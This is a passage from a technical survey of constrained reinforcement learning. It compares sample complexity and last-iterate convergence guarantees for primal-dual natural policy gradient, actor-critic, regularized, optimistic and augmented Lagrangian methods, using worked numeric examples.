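where α_k is the step size and Proj keeps the length of w at or below W. The algorithm takes K such steps for reward and K for utility, averages the iterates with more weight on the later ones, and combines the results as w_r + λw_g. Then it updates the policy.

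How fast SGD converges depends on the curvature of the regression error. **Fisher non-degeneracy** is the assumption that the eigenvalues of F(θ) are all at least a fixed σ_F > 0, for every θ. Equivalently, the average of (w · ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s))² is at least σ_F for every unit vector w, so moving θ in any direction noticeably changes the policy's behaviour. The regression error then curves upwards in every direction and has a single minimum.

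Ding and colleagues use α_k = 2/(σ_F(k+1)). A step of this size removes a fraction of order 1/k from the remaining squared error and adds noise of order 1/k². The two effects balance when the squared error is itself of order 1/k. The standard SGD result they cite makes this precise: after K steps,

ε_est ≤ 2G² / (σ_F (K+1)), with G² = 4L² ( W²L² + 2/(1−γ)² ),

where L is an upper bound on the length of the score function. The term 2/(1−γ)² accounts for the noise in the rollouts. At γ = 0.9 it is 200, close to the variance of 180 in the example with constant rewards.

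The multiplier update needs far less care. The algorithm directly uses an estimate of V_g from one more rollout, started from ρ. Because λ^(t) is fixed before this rollout begins, the noise drops out of the product of λ^(t) and the estimated violation in the average gap bound. Only the variance of the estimate remains, multiplied by η₂, and that term shrinks like 1/√T.

### Counting trajectories

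Inserting the SGD error into the theorem for general smooth policies gives

average optimality gap ≤ C₅ / ((1−γ)⁵ √T) + (1 + 2/ξ)/(1−γ)³ · [ √ε_bias + √( 2κG²/(σ_F (K+1)) ) ],

average constraint violation ≤ C₆ / ((1−γ)⁴ √T) + (2 + ξ)/(1−γ)² · [ √ε_bias + √( 2κG²/(σ_F (K+1)) ) ].

C₅ and C₆ are the earlier constants C₃ and C₄ with 2 + log|A| in place of 1 + log|A|. The extra factor 1/(1−γ) in front of the brackets comes from rounding up the 1/√(1−γ) that previously appeared beside ε_est.

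Apart from the transfer error, the bound is a multiple of 1/√T plus a multiple of 1/√K, where T is the number of updates and K is the number of samples per update. Bringing both terms below ε takes on the order of 1/ε² updates with on the order of 1/ε² samples each, for a total of order 1/ε⁴ samples. Halving ε therefore takes about 16 times as many samples.

The constants are enormous. With γ = 0.9, ξ = 1, four actions, β = L = 1, W = 10 and σ_F = 0.1, Fisher non-degeneracy under ν₀ also caps κ at L²/σ_F = 10. Reducing the sampling term of the gap to 1 then takes about 2 × 10¹² samples per update, and the first term still requires about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ updates. Nobody could run this, so the theorem is useful for comparing how the required numbers of samples and updates grow, but not for planning a training run.

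### The role of Fisher non-degeneracy

Without the curvature assumption, SGD still converges, but its excess error shrinks only like 1/√K. The bound on the gap contains the square root of that error, so the sampling term falls like K^(−1/4), the rate that Ding and colleagues mention for less restrictive policy classes. K must then be of order 1/ε⁴, which raises the total to order 1/ε⁶ trajectories. Ignoring constants, an error of 0.1 takes a million trajectories instead of 10,000, and halving the error multiplies the number of trajectories by 64 instead of 16.

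Tabular softmax violates the assumption because adding the same amount to all the scores of a state leaves the policy unchanged, so the Fisher matrix has an eigenvalue of 0. The assumption still fails after the redundant score is removed. With two arms and one parameter for the difference between their scores, the Fisher matrix is the single number p(1−p), which is 0.25 at the solution p = 0.5 and approaches 0 as the policy becomes deterministic.

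How far p(1−p) falls during training depends on the step sizes. In the earlier run of 10,000 steps with the tabular theorem's large η₁, the score difference reaches about 70 before the multiplier reverses its growth, and p(1−p) drops to about 10⁻³⁰. With η₁ = η₂ = 0.01, the values that the sample-based theorem prescribes for the same number of steps, the exact-gradient iterates swing only between roughly p = 0.1 and p = 0.9, and p(1−p) stays above 0.07. The assumption covers every θ, though, so this one-parameter class fails it even if a particular run never reaches values of θ where p(1−p) is close to zero.

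Ding and colleagues' version also requires the eigenvalue bound to hold under every distribution ν over state-action pairs. Taken literally, this is impossible with two or more parameters, because a distribution concentrated on one pair gives a matrix of rank one. The SGD argument requires the bound only under the distributions from which its data are sampled.

Their log-linear theorem replaces the condition with a milder one. It regresses Q on the features φ(s, a), so the matrix that must have large eigenvalues is the average of φ(s, a)φ(s, a)ᵀ, and the condition can hold even when the policy is deterministic. For a table, where each state-action pair has its own indicator feature, the smallest eigenvalue is the probability of the rarest pair in the training data. That probability is at least 1−γ times the pair's probability under ν₀. In the grid world with 84 pairs, a uniform ν₀ and γ =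 0.9, this gives σ_F ≥ 0.0012. The 1/ε⁴ count therefore does apply to tabular softmax, though with a small σ_F. Whether neural network policies satisfy Fisher non-degeneracy depends on the architecture.

### From 1/ε⁶ to 1/ε⁴, with no average violation

The 2020 version of NPG-PD needed 1/ε⁶ samples for general policies, but Ding and colleagues say this result holds only for bounded value estimates. A sum along a randomly stopped rollout has no upper bound, since the rollout can last any number of steps. Their later analysis requires only a finite second moment.

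Bai, Bedi and Aggarwal (2022), in *Achieving Zero Constraint Violation for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, also reached 1/ε⁴ and removed the average violation. Their method, C-NPG-PD, runs NPG-PD with a stricter threshold b + δ, as described earlier for the tabular case. Each update uses one batch of samples for the regression and another of the same size to estimate the utility value.

Bai and colleagues keep the policy step size η₁ constant, rather than using 1/√T to control the curvature error, and show that the squared gradient of the Lagrangian becomes small on average. Under Fisher non-degeneracy, a small gradient implies a small natural gradient, so the curvature error vanishes without small steps. This does not improve the final exponent, because the multiplier still contributes 1/√T and the regression 1/√K.

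With m constraints, the total in their theorem is of order

m⁴ / ( (1−γ)⁸ ξ⁴ ε⁴ )

trajectories, after substituting the upper limit 2/((1−γ)ξ) for the multiplier. Halving the slack costs a factor of 16, as much as halving ε, and so does doubling the number of constraints.

The weak point is the choice of δ, which requires the user to know the transfer error before training because δ contains ξ√ε_bias in addition to terms that shrink with more data. Here ε_bias refers to the combined advantage A_r + λA_g at every multiplier in the interval. In the earlier example with γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and typical errors of 0.1 in each advantage, the combined error could reach 2.1. The prescribed δ would then be at least 2.1, but the Slater policy only guarantees feasibility for a tightening of up to 1. Keeping this part of δ below 0.5 would require typical errors of about 0.024.

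Bai and colleagues also assume that the policy class can approximate every policy defined by an occupancy measure to within a second error, ε_bias2, in each action probability. They use this assumption to compare the original problem with the tightened one, because strong duality may fail within the class. The approximation error adds a term of order ε_bias2/(1−γ)² to the gap. Bai and colleagues leave open how the two errors are related.

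The experiment uses a random constrained MDP with 10 states, 5 actions and γ = 0.8, a policy with 35 features, and 100 samples per regression. Over 7,000 updates, the violation fell below zero with δ = 0.5 but stayed positive with δ = 0. The reward converged about equally well in both runs. Because δ was fixed rather than set to the theorem's value, the test supports tightening the constraint more than it supports the theorem's formula for δ.

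### Why 1/ε² samples can be enough

Using 1/ε² samples for each policy update gives a precise direction for one small step, after which the policy changes and a new direction must be estimated. *Sample-Efficient Constrained Reinforcement Learning with General Parameterization* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) shows that most of this precision is unnecessary. Its method, PD-ANPG, uses only about log(1/ε) samples per update.

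The argument starts from the smoothness inequality of the function-approximation proof. Write ω for the estimated natural gradient, so that the policy step is η₁ω. Averaged over the optimal policy's states and actions, the log-probability of its actions rises by at least

η₁ ω · E_{ν*}[ ∇_θ log π_θ(a | s) ] − (β/2) η₁² ‖ω‖².

The expectation in the first term depends on the current policy but not on the samples drawn for this update. Averaging over the samples therefore replaces ω with its mean ω̄, and noise around the mean cancels. The first-order error is then at most L‖ω̄ − ω*‖, where ω* is the exact natural gradient, and comes only from bias. The corresponding bound by Bai and colleagues uses the average of ‖ω − ω*‖, which includes the noise and falls only as 1/√K. In the new proof, the noise appears only in the second term, where the small step size η₁ suppresses it.

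Over many updates, a constant bias builds up faster than independent noise. With η₁ = 0.01 and 10,000 updates, independent noise with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction adds up to a displacement of about 0.01 · √10,000 = 1, while a constant bias of 0.1 adds up to about 0.01 · 10,000 · 0.1 = 10.

So the inner loop has to produce a direction with very little bias, and it may be noisy. PD-ANPG uses accelerated SGD, a form of SGD with momentum: it keeps a second sequence that accumulates past gradients, evaluates each new gradient at a mixture of the two sequences, and returns the average of the second half of the iterates. The regression gradient is linear in ω and its estimates are unbiased. The mean of the iterates therefore follows exactly the path that the algorithm would take with noise-free gradients, and on a problem with curvature everywhere that path approaches the solution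 exponentially fast. Mondal and Aggarwal obtain

‖ω̄ − ω*‖ ≤ constant · exp( −σ_F K/(40L²) ).

With σ_F = 0.1 and L = 1, halving the bias takes 400 · log 2 ≈ 277 more samples per update, however small the bias already is. Under the old requirement, halving the bias would have quadrupled the number of samples.

The total error, apart from the transfer error, is then of order exp(−cK) + 1/√T for some constant c. Choosing T of order 1/((1−γ)⁶ε²) and K of order log(1/ε), with about 1/(1−γ) environment steps per sample, gives

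1 / ( (1−γ)⁷ ε² )

steps up to logarithmic factors. Halving ε multiplies the cost by about four.

The exponent may not require momentum. The mean of plain SGD with a small constant step also follows noise-free gradient descent, which converges exponentially on the same regression, so the argument should carry over as long as the noise stays bounded. The published exponent σ_F/L² also has the form one would expect without acceleration. A projection like the one Ding and colleagues use breaks the argument as stated, because it is not linear, so the mean of the projected iterates need not follow the noise-free path.

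PD-ANPG's sample complexity has the same dependence on ε as a lower bound of order 1/((1−γ)⁵ε²) that Vaswani, Yang and Szepesvári published in 2022. Some constrained MDPs require at least that many samples with any algorithm. PD-ANPG's rate exceeds the lower bound by a factor of 1/(1−γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9. The gap could be larger, because Bai and colleagues list this lower bound for methods with zero constraint violation, whereas PD-ANPG tolerates a violation of ε.

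Cheaper sampling does nothing about the policy class. The guarantee of Mondal and Aggarwal is

average optimality gap ≤ √ε_bias + ε and average constraint violation ≤ (1−γ)ξ√ε_bias + ε,

which looks much better than the earlier theorems, with their large coefficients. But their ε_bias measures the error of the combined advantage divided by 1−γ. With errors of 0.1 in both advantages, γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1, √ε_bias can be 2.1/0.1 = 21. The bias terms are then 21 for the gap and 2.1 for the violation, exactly the unrounded values from the theorem of Ding and colleagues.

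The violation bound also averages over repeated runs as well as over the policies within a run. A method that always played arm 1 in half of its runs and always arm 2 in the other half would have zero expected gap and zero expected violation on the two-armed problem. Nothing suggests that PD-ANPG behaves like this, but the bound does not exclude it. (A regularized successor, PDR-ANPG, comes with a guarantee for the final policy.)

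### Learned critics on a single trajectory

All of these methods discard a rollout after using it for one estimate, and most also need to restart from chosen states. Actor-critic methods keep an estimate of the value function, called the critic, and update it while the agent moves through the environment. A linear critic has the form V̂(s) = ζ · φ(s). In the discounted case, after a transition from s to s′ with reward r, the critic shifts V̂(s) towards r + γV̂(s′), because the true value V(s) equals r + γV(s′) on average. The policy, or actor, can use r + γV̂(s′) − V̂(s) as its estimate of the advantage.

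Zeng, Doan and Romberg (2021), in *Finite-Time Complexity of Online Primal-Dual Natural Actor-Critic Algorithm*, study constrained MDPs and update the policy, multiplier and critic along one continuous trajectory, with step sizes of different orders. They describe their analysis as the first finite-time analysis of an online primal-dual actor-critic method for this problem. Bai and colleagues, and Mondal and Aggarwal, both list its sample complexity as 1/ε⁶ for tabular softmax policies. A slow rate is unsurprising, because each new sample depends on the previous one and the critic is always evaluating a policy that has since changed.

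*Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (Xu, Ganesh and colleagues, 2025) uses long-run averages per step instead of discounted sums. Its method needs on the order of 1/ε² steps on a single trajectory. After N steps, the average optimality gap and average constraint violation are of order 1/√N up to logarithmic factors, which matches the lower bound in N. The best earlier rate for general policies in this setting was N^(−1/5), at which halving the error takes 32 times as many steps.

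Like PD-ANPG, the algorithm of Xu and colleagues makes many policy updates with short inner loops. The number of updates is nearly proportional to N, and the inner loops have almost constant length. Xu and colleagues note that methods for unconstrained problems typically use about √N updates with √N inner steps each. They use more updates because the multiplier in a constrained problem moves once per policy update, so √N updates would leave an error of order N^(−1/4).

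On a single trajectory, short inner loops can give biased estimates because the first states after an update still reflect the previous policy. Multi-level Monte Carlo reduces this bias while using few samples on average. The algorithm draws a random level j with probability 2^(−j) and collects 2^j consecutive samples. It subtracts the average over half of them from the average over all of them, multiplies the difference by 2^j, and adds the result to an estimate from a single sample. In expectation, the differences telescope, and the estimate equals an average over the longest allowed stretch. If that stretch is 1,024 steps, the method uses about 10 samples on average but has the same bias as a 1,024-step average. The estimates are noisier, but small policy steps can limit the effect of the noise.

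The 1/√N rate requires knowing the mixing time τ, the number of steps after which the distribution of the agent's state is close to its long-run distribution, whatever the starting state. If τ is unknown, the rate is N^(−(0.5−a)) for any chosen a > 0, but only once N exceeds about τ^(2/a). For τ = 10 and a = 0.1, this threshold is 10²⁰ steps, ignoring constants and logarithms. Raising a to 0.25 lowers the threshold to 10⁸ steps but slows the rate to N^(−1/4). The analysis also requires every policy to reach every state eventually, which rules out states that the agent cannot leave.

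If no choice of ζ makes V̂ equal to the true value function, the critic biases the advantage estimates, and more data cannot remove that bias. The argument behind PD-ANPG shows that bias in the update direction adds its full size to the error. An error in V̂(s) at the state where the agent acts does not bias the gradient estimate, because it is the same for every action and the score function averages to zero over the policy's actions. Errors at the next state s′ do bias it, because different actions lead to different next states.

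One can bound the damage with the same first-order term. Let e be the root mean square error that the critic causes in the combined advantage, on the current policy's states and actions. In the discounted setting, the resulting error in the natural gradient has length at most e/((1−γ)√σ_F), so it adds up to

L e / ( (1−γ) √σ_F )

to the bound on the Lagrangian error. With L = 1, σ_F = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and e = 0.1, this is about 3.2 on a scale where values reach 10. It comes on top of the transfer error: the critic may be unable to represent the values, and the policy may be unable to follow the advantages. Neural critics raise further questions of their own.

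A biased critic does more harm when its estimates are also used to update the multiplier, as in the method of Zeng and colleagues. Suppose a critic overestimates utility by 0.1 in the two-armed problem. The multiplier stops moving when the estimated utility equals 0.5, at p = 0.6, where the policy's true utility is 0.1 below the threshold. More training does not correct this error. Xu and colleagues avoid it by estimating the long-run average utility directly, as a single number that does not depend on the critic's features.

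*Robust* constrained problems, in which the constraint must hold for the worst transition probabilities in a given set, still require more samples. *Primal-Only Actor Critic Algorithm for Robust Constrained Average Cost MDPs* (2025) gives a sample complexity of order 1/ε⁴ for average costs under a slack assumption, using a method without a multiplier. It also lists sample complexities between 1/ε⁴ and 1/ε⁶ for discounted robust problems.

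### Comparing the rates

The table covers only average-iterate guarantees. All rates omit logarithmic factors, and the rates for general policies hold up to the transfer error. "Restarts" means that the algorithm must be able to start rollouts from a state it has already sampled.

| Method | Policy class | Samples for error ε | Cost of halving ε | Sampling access | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
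| NPG-PD, 2020 version | General smooth | 1/((1−γ)⁸ε⁶) | 64 times | Generative model | Bounded value estimates |
| NPG-PD, Ding and colleagues | General smooth | 1/ε⁴ trajectories (1/ε⁶ with the fallback rate) | 16 times (64 times) | Restarts | Fisher non-degeneracy for 1/ε⁴ |
| C-NPG-PD, Bai and colleagues | General smooth | 1/((1−γ)⁸ε⁴) trajectories, zero average violation | 16 times | Restarts | Fisher non-degeneracy, rich class, known slack and transfer error |
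| PD-ANPG, Mondal and Aggarwal | General smooth | 1/((1−γ)⁷ε²) steps | 4 times | Restarts | Fisher non-degeneracy, Slater policy in the class |
| Online actor-critic, Zeng and colleagues | Tabular softmax | 1/ε⁶ | 64 times | One trajectory | Separate step sizes for policy, multiplier and critic |
| Average-reward actor-critic, Xu and colleagues | General | 1/ε² steps | 4 times | One trajectory | Every policy ergodic, known mixing time, accurate linear critic |

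Published comparisons are inconsistent on some entries. Bai and colleagues say C-NPG-PD needs no generative model (a simulator that can start from any state and action), but their estimation procedure lists one as an input. Their paper and Mondal and Aggarwal's both say the 2020 version of NPG-PD needs 1/ε² samples for tabular softmax, while Ding and colleagues give 1/ε⁴ trajectories for their own sample-based method in the tabular case.

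The two bounds also use different units, trajectories for C-NPG-PD and steps for PD-ANPG. A trajectory takes about 1/(1−γ) steps, so C-NPG-PD needs on the order of 1/((1−γ)⁹ε⁴) steps. In steps, PD-ANPG improves on C-NPG-PD by a factor of 1/((1−γ)²ε²), which is one power of 1/(1−γ) more than Mondal and Aggarwal claim. At γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, this factor is 10,000, ignoring constants and logarithms.

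## Guarantees for the final policy instead of the average

The guarantees so far concern averages over a training run, but practitioners usually deploy the last policy. Under plain NPG-PD, that policy can stay far from the solution forever, even with exact gradients. Several methods change the updates to prevent this, but they have slower proven rates, need extra computation or place much stricter limits on the approximation error.

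### Why the iterates circle

In the two-armed problem with threshold 0.5, let x be the difference between the two scores, so that arm 1 has probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). With very small steps, NPG-PD follows

x′ = η₁ (1 − λ) and λ′ = η₂ (p − ½).

Along this path the quantity

J(x, λ) = η₁ (λ − 1)²/2 + η₂ ( log(1 + eˣ) − x/2 )

never changes. Its rate of change is η₁(λ − 1)λ′ + η₂(p − ½)x′, and the two terms cancel. J is smallest at the solution, x = 0 and λ = 1, and its level curves are closed loops around that point. The policy and the multiplier therefore circle the solution without approaching it. With equal step sizes and a start at p = 0.5 and λ = 0, this produces the swings between about p = 0.10 and p = 0.90 mentioned earlier.

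The averages over a full loop are nevertheless exactly right. x returns to its starting value, so 1 − λ averages to zero. The multiplier λ also returns to its starting value, so p averages ½. The quality of the final policy depends on where in the loop training stops. If it stops at p = 0.90, the final policy misses the threshold by 0.4.

Steps of finite size make this worse. Each step moves along the tangent of the current loop, and the tangent of a strictly convex loop lies outside it, so J increases at every step. With η₁ = η₂ = 0.1, a small loop takes about 126 steps and grows by about 17% each time around. A run that starts close to the solution spirals away from it until the multiplier reaches 0 and the projection stops the growth. If both step sizes are 1/√T, a small loop still grows, but only by about 13% over all T steps. Updating the multiplier with the new policy instead of the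 old one removes the outward drift near the solution, but the iterates keep circling.

### Regularizing the policy and the multiplier

In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding and colleagues stop the circling by adding two terms to the Lagrangian:

L_τ(π, λ) = L(π, λ) + τ H(π) + (τ/2) λ².

H(π) is the policy's discounted entropy, the expected sum of −γ^t log π(a_t | s_t). The policy maximizes L_τ and the multiplier minimizes it, so the added terms favour random policies and small multipliers. These terms give L_τ a unique saddle point (π_τ, λ_τ), where changing the policy alone cannot increase L_τ and changing the multiplier alone cannot decrease it.

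Their method, RPG-PD, uses the updates

π_new(a | s) ∝ π(a | s) exp( η Q(s, a) ) and λ_new = Proj[ (1 − ητ) λ − η (V_g − b) ],

where Q is the state-action value for the reward r + λg − τ log π. The last part of this reward multiplies the old log-probabilities by 1 − ητ, just as the second update multiplies the old multiplier by 1 − ητ. Both variables gradually forget their past, which damps the oscillation. Since log π is unbounded near zero, the method also keeps every action's probability above a small minimum.

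The proof tracks one distance to the regularized saddle point,

Φ_t = KL_t + ½ (λ_τ − λ_t)²,

where KL_t is the KL divergence from π_τ to π_t, averaged over the states that π_τ visits and divided by 1−γ. The policy step satisfies

KL_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ) KL_t − η [ L_τ(π_τ, λ_t) − L_τ(π_t, λ_t) ] + terms of order η².

The performance difference lemma supplies the bracket. The factor 1 − ητ appears because the average of −log π_t under π_τ equals the entropy of π_τ plus the divergence between the two policies. For the multiplier, expanding the square gives

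½ (λ_τ − λ_{t+1})² ≤ (1 − ητ) · ½ (λ_τ − λ_t)² − η [ L_τ(π_t, λ_t) − L_τ(π_t, λ_τ) ] + terms of order η².

When we add the two inequalities, L_τ(π_t, λ_t) cancels and −η [ L_τ(π_τ, λ_t) − L_τ(π_t, λ_τ) ] remains. At a saddle point the first value in this bracket is at least as large as the second, so the remainder is never positive. Therefore

Φ_{t+1} ≤ (1 − ητ) Φ_t + η² C²

for a constant C, which is about 110 when γ = 0.9 and ξ = 1. The distance shrinks geometrically until it is of order ηC²/τ. With τ = 0 the same argument only shows that Φ grows by at most η²C² per step, which is compatible with endless circling.

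### What the regularization costs

The method converges to the solution of the regularized problem, which differs from the original one. For the two arms, setting the derivatives of L_τ to zero gives

x = (1 − λ)/τ and p = ½ + τλ.

At τ = 0.05, λ is about 0.990 and p is about 0.5495, so the utility is 0.4505 instead of 0.5, however long the method runs. Almost all of this violation comes from the quadratic term, which shrinks the multiplier a little at every step. Only a lasting violation can offset that shrinkage and keep λ at about 0.990.

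The same reasoning applies to any problem with one constraint. If λ_τ lies inside its interval and is positive, the regularized solution violates the constraint by exactly τλ_τ. For example, a multiplier of 10 with τ = 0.05 gives a violation of 0.5. The reward falls short of V_r* by at most τ log|A|/(1−γ), because the entropy is at most log|A|/(1−γ).

A stricter threshold can compensate for the violation. If we train on the two arms with a threshold of 0.55 and τ = 0.05, the regularized solution is λ = 1 and p = 0.5, which solves the original problem exactly. Ding and colleagues prove that, with a suitable tightening, RPG-PD's policies at late steps are feasible and have near-optimal reward. Unlike the earlier tightening results, which cover the average, this one applies to each of those policies.

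A smaller τ reduces the bias but slows convergence. Near the two-armed solution at τ = 0.05, the iterates spiral inward if η is below 0.4. With η = 0.1, reducing their distance to the solution by a factor of ten takes about 610 steps. At τ = 0.005, the violation falls to about 0.005, but η has to stay below 0.04. With η = 0.01, the same reduction in distance takes about 61,000 steps, so making the bias ten times smaller takes about 100 times as many steps.

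The general theorem gives a worse bound because a KL divergence controls the square of the difference between action probabilities, so the value error is of order √Φ. Reducing this error to ε requires η/τ of order ε², and the number of updates is then of order 1/(ητ) = 1/(ε²τ²). Ding and colleagues choose τ of order ε², which gives 1/ε⁶ updates up to logarithmic factors. The bias formulas above suggest that τ of order ε, and hence 1/ε⁴ updates, would be enough. The interval for the multiplier would then have to contain λ_τ, which can slightly exceed their upper limit of 1/((1−γ)ξ).

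Even with this larger τ, the constants are so large that, for γ = 0.9, ξ = 1 and four actions, the contraction bound guarantees a gap and violation of at most 1 only after several hundred billion updates. The average-iterate theorem for NPG-PD bounds the gap by 1 after 490,000 updates.

In an experiment with a step size of 0.1 for every method and τ = 0.08, Ding and colleagues found that RPG-PD's early oscillations died out. Its final policy met the constraint with a reward slightly below the maximum, whereas NPG-PD was still oscillating at the end and violated the constraint.

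### Optimistic updates

Optimistic methods can also stop the circling without changing the problem. They first take a provisional step using the previous gradient and evaluate the gradient there. They then go back to the starting point and take the actual step with this new gradient. Because the new gradient comes from slightly further along the path, the step turns inward earlier.

In the two-arm example, suppose a method takes projected gradient steps on the action probabilities and the multiplier. While p is strictly between 0 and 1, the updates are linear, so one can compute their effect exactly. With a step size of 0.1, each plain step increases the distance from the solution by about 0.25%, while each optimistic step eventually reduces it by about the same percentage. Optimistic steps therefore converge to the true solution, where p = 0.5, and take about 920 steps to reduce the distance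 tenfold.

Ding and colleagues extend this idea to constrained MDPs in a method called OPG-PD. They prove that the distance to the set of optimal policies and multipliers shrinks geometrically. They also show, as a corollary, that reaching error ε takes on the order of log²(1/ε) updates. In their experiment, OPG-PD reached the highest reward among the methods that satisfied the constraint, with almost no oscillation.

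The proof assumes that the starting distribution covers every state and that all optimal policies have the same state visitation distribution. The rate also contains a constant c that depends on the problem in an unspecified way. In the grid world with 21 states and 4 actions, the bound takes about 10²⁵ updates to halve if γ = 0.9, ξ = 1, the start is uniform, c = 1 and the distribution mismatch is at its upper limit of 21. A geometric rate therefore doesn't guarantee fast convergence, although the two-armed calculation shows that the method can be much faster than its bound.

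*Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also discusses ReLOAD, an optimistic method by Moskovitz and colleagues whose convergence theorem gives no explicit rate. In the paper's tabular experiment, ReLOAD oscillated rapidly at first but eventually converged.

### Dual descent with an inner solver

Dual descent removes the circling by making the policy a function of the multiplier. For each λ, an inner solver finds the best policy for the entropy-regularized Lagrangian, and only then does the multiplier take a step. On the two arms the inner solution is

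p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(1−λ)/τ)).

Near λ = 1, a multiplier step of size β multiplies the distance to 1 by 1 − β/(4τ). With τ = 0.05 and β = 0.1, the distance halves at every step. Without a quadratic term, the multiplier stops changing only when the utility equals the threshold, so entropy lowers the reward but causes no constraint violation in the limit.

The weakness is that the policy is very sensitive to small errors in λ. At τ = 0.05, an error of 0.01 in the multiplier changes p by about 0.05, and at τ = 0.005 the same error changes p by almost 0.4. The multiplier therefore has to be more accurate than the policy recovered from it.

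Ying, Ding and Lavaei used this scheme with Nesterov acceleration in *A Dual Approach to Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Entropy Regularization*. Lu and colleagues list its complexity as 1/ε² policy gradient evaluations, up to logarithmic factors, if the starting distribution covers every state. They also list a complexity of order log(1/ε) for a method by Gladin and colleagues, but this bound holds only when ε is very small.

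In *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs*, Lu and colleagues remove the coverage condition. Their first version uses plain gradient descent on the dual function and needs on the order of 1/ε⁴ gradient evaluations. If the dual function is within Δ of its minimum, the error of the recovered policy is of order √(Δ/τ) + τ. To get an error of order ε with τ of order ε, Δ must be of order ε³. After T gradient descent steps with step size of order τ, Δ is of order 1/(τT), so T must be of order 1/ε⁴.

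Adding a quadratic term (μ/2)λ², as Li and colleagues did, lowers the number of steps to 1/ε² up to a logarithmic factor. This is the step count given earlier for plain gradient descent on a dual function smoothed in this way, with τ and μ of order ε. The algorithm is simpler than the accelerated method and matches its step count, but it brings back a constraint violation of order μ.

### Reducing the inner loop to one step

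Each of these dual steps requires solving an entropy-regularized MDP almost exactly. Lu and colleagues show that one natural gradient step is enough if it starts from the previous policy. When the multiplier changes slowly, the best policy for it also changes slowly, so the current policy can stay close to it with one step per update.

They use the largest allowed policy step, which replaces the policy with one proportional to exp(Q/τ). On the two arms with γ = 0, this solves the inner problem exactly, so the single-step method coincides with dual descent. With a longer horizon, Q depends on what the old policy does later, so an error remains. Let L_t be the largest difference, over all states and actions, between the logarithms of the current policy and the best policy for λ_t. For one constraint and γ = 0.9,

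L_{t+1} ≤ 9 ( 20 |λ_{t+1} − λ_t| / τ + L_t )².

If the multiplier does not change, an error of 0.01 becomes at most 0.0009. An error of 0.2 could grow to 0.36, so the bound is useful only once the policy is already close. The method therefore starts by solving the first inner problem accurately, which takes on the order of log(1/ε) steps.

The squaring determines the final rate. Errors in the dual gradient accumulate to an error of order L/μ in the multiplier, which becomes an error of order L/(μτ) in the policy. With τ and μ of order ε, L must therefore be of order ε³. Since L settles near (β/τ)², the multiplier step β can be of order ε^2.5, and the total number of steps is of order 1/(βμ), or 1/ε^3.5. The exponent falls to 2.75 with two inner steps and 2.375 with three, and it approaches 2 with more. An analysis that uses neither the accurate start nor the squaring gives 1/ε⁵.

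After the last multiplier update, the algorithm runs additional natural gradient steps from the initial policy at the final λ and returns the resulting policy. The guarantee therefore applies to this recovered policy, whereas in RPG-PD it applies to the policy that training itself produces.

Lu and colleagues tested the single-step method on the two arms, where it converged while NPG-PD oscillated. In a second tabular experiment, it converged fastest among the last-iterate methods they compared. They tuned every method with a grid search that kept only settings whose final violation was at most 0.001. This is a fair way to compare what the methods can achieve, but it gives little information about how hard they are to tune.

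### A penalty on the violation

The augmented Lagrangian method of Lu and colleagues adds a quadratic penalty for violations. For a fixed λ, the policy improves a reward of r + wg with the weight

w = max( 0, λ + β (b − V_g) ),

where β is now the size of the penalty. The weight changes while the policy changes, as the policy's utility rises or falls.

In the two-arm example, the inner solution is p = ½ + (1−λ)/β for λ between 0 and 1 and β of at least 2. At λ = 1, every policy maximizes the ordinary Lagrangian, but the penalty makes p = 0.5 the only maximizer. The multiplier update raises λ by β/2 times the violation, which halves the distance between λ and 1. Starting from λ = 0 with β = 10, the policies have p = 0.6, 0.55 and 0.525. They approach the true solution with β fixed, so the method has no permanent bias.

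The proof uses occupancy measures, in which the penalized problem is concave. The general theorem requires on the order of 1/ε² multiplier updates, and update t must solve its inner problem to accuracy 1/t². The inner solver's error falls like 1/K after K steps, so update t takes on the order of t² steps. Summing t² over 1/ε² updates gives on the order of 1/ε⁶ gradient evaluations. The inner bound also contains the factor 1/ρ_min², where ρ_min is the smallest starting probability of any state. This factor is 441 for the grid world with 21 equally likely starting states, and it is infinite if any state has starting probability zero.

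### Last-iterate guarantees for restricted policy classes

Approximation error enters the contraction argument for RPG-PD as one more term. For log-linear policies, Ding and colleagues show that Φ eventually falls to at most the earlier term of order η/τ plus

(2/τ) [ √(|A| ε_bias) + √(|A| κ ε_est) ].

The transfer error ε_bias is defined as before, except that the target Q now includes the entropy reward. Strong duality inside the class is again unnecessary.

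The guarantee for the final policy is much more sensitive to approximation error than the guarantee for the average, because it involves a division by τ and a square root to convert Φ into values. With γ = 0.9, four actions, τ = 0.05, ε_bias = 10⁻⁸ and no estimation error, the extra term in Φ is 0.008, which allows a value error of about 2. In the average-iterate theorem for log-linear policies with ξ = 1, the same ε_bias contributes only 0.12 to the gap.

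Ignoring constants, the value error stays below ε only if √ε_bias is at most ε²τ. With τ of order ε², ε_bias must be of order ε⁸. Ding and colleagues state this condition for reaching error ε in 1/ε⁶ updates.

*Last-Iterate Convergence of General Parameterized Policies in Constrained MDPs* (Mondal and Aggarwal, 2024) uses τ of order ε, which relaxes the condition to ε⁶ and reduces the number of samples needed to 1/ε⁴. Its method, PDR-ANPG, combines the two regularizers with the accelerated inner loop of PD-ANPG.

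Entropy makes sampling harder because −log π(a | s) is very large for a rare action. PDR-ANPG therefore estimates the advantage of every action in a visited state, rather than of one sampled action, and averages the estimates using the policy's probabilities as weights. This keeps the variance bounded, because a probability multiplied by the square of its logarithm is bounded. Each gradient estimate then takes on the order of |A|/(1−γ) environment steps and requires repeated restarts from the same state.

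For a fixed transfer error ε_bias, the final policy's optimality gap and constraint violation are guaranteed to be of order ε + ε_bias^(1/6). The sixth root comes from choosing τ to balance the regularization bias τ against the approximation term ε_bias^(1/4)/√τ. Even ε_bias = 10⁻⁶ leaves an error of order 0.1. Once ε is below ε_bias^(1/6), the complexity grows only like 1/ε², but the total error stays of order ε_bias^(1/6).

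The printed number of policy updates, 2/(ε²τ²), is too small by a logarithmic factor. With the prescribed step size, that many updates reduce the initial distance only by a factor of e², or about 7. Multiplying the number of updates by log(1/ε) fixes this without changing the stated rate, which already omits logarithmic factors.

### Regularizing only the multiplier

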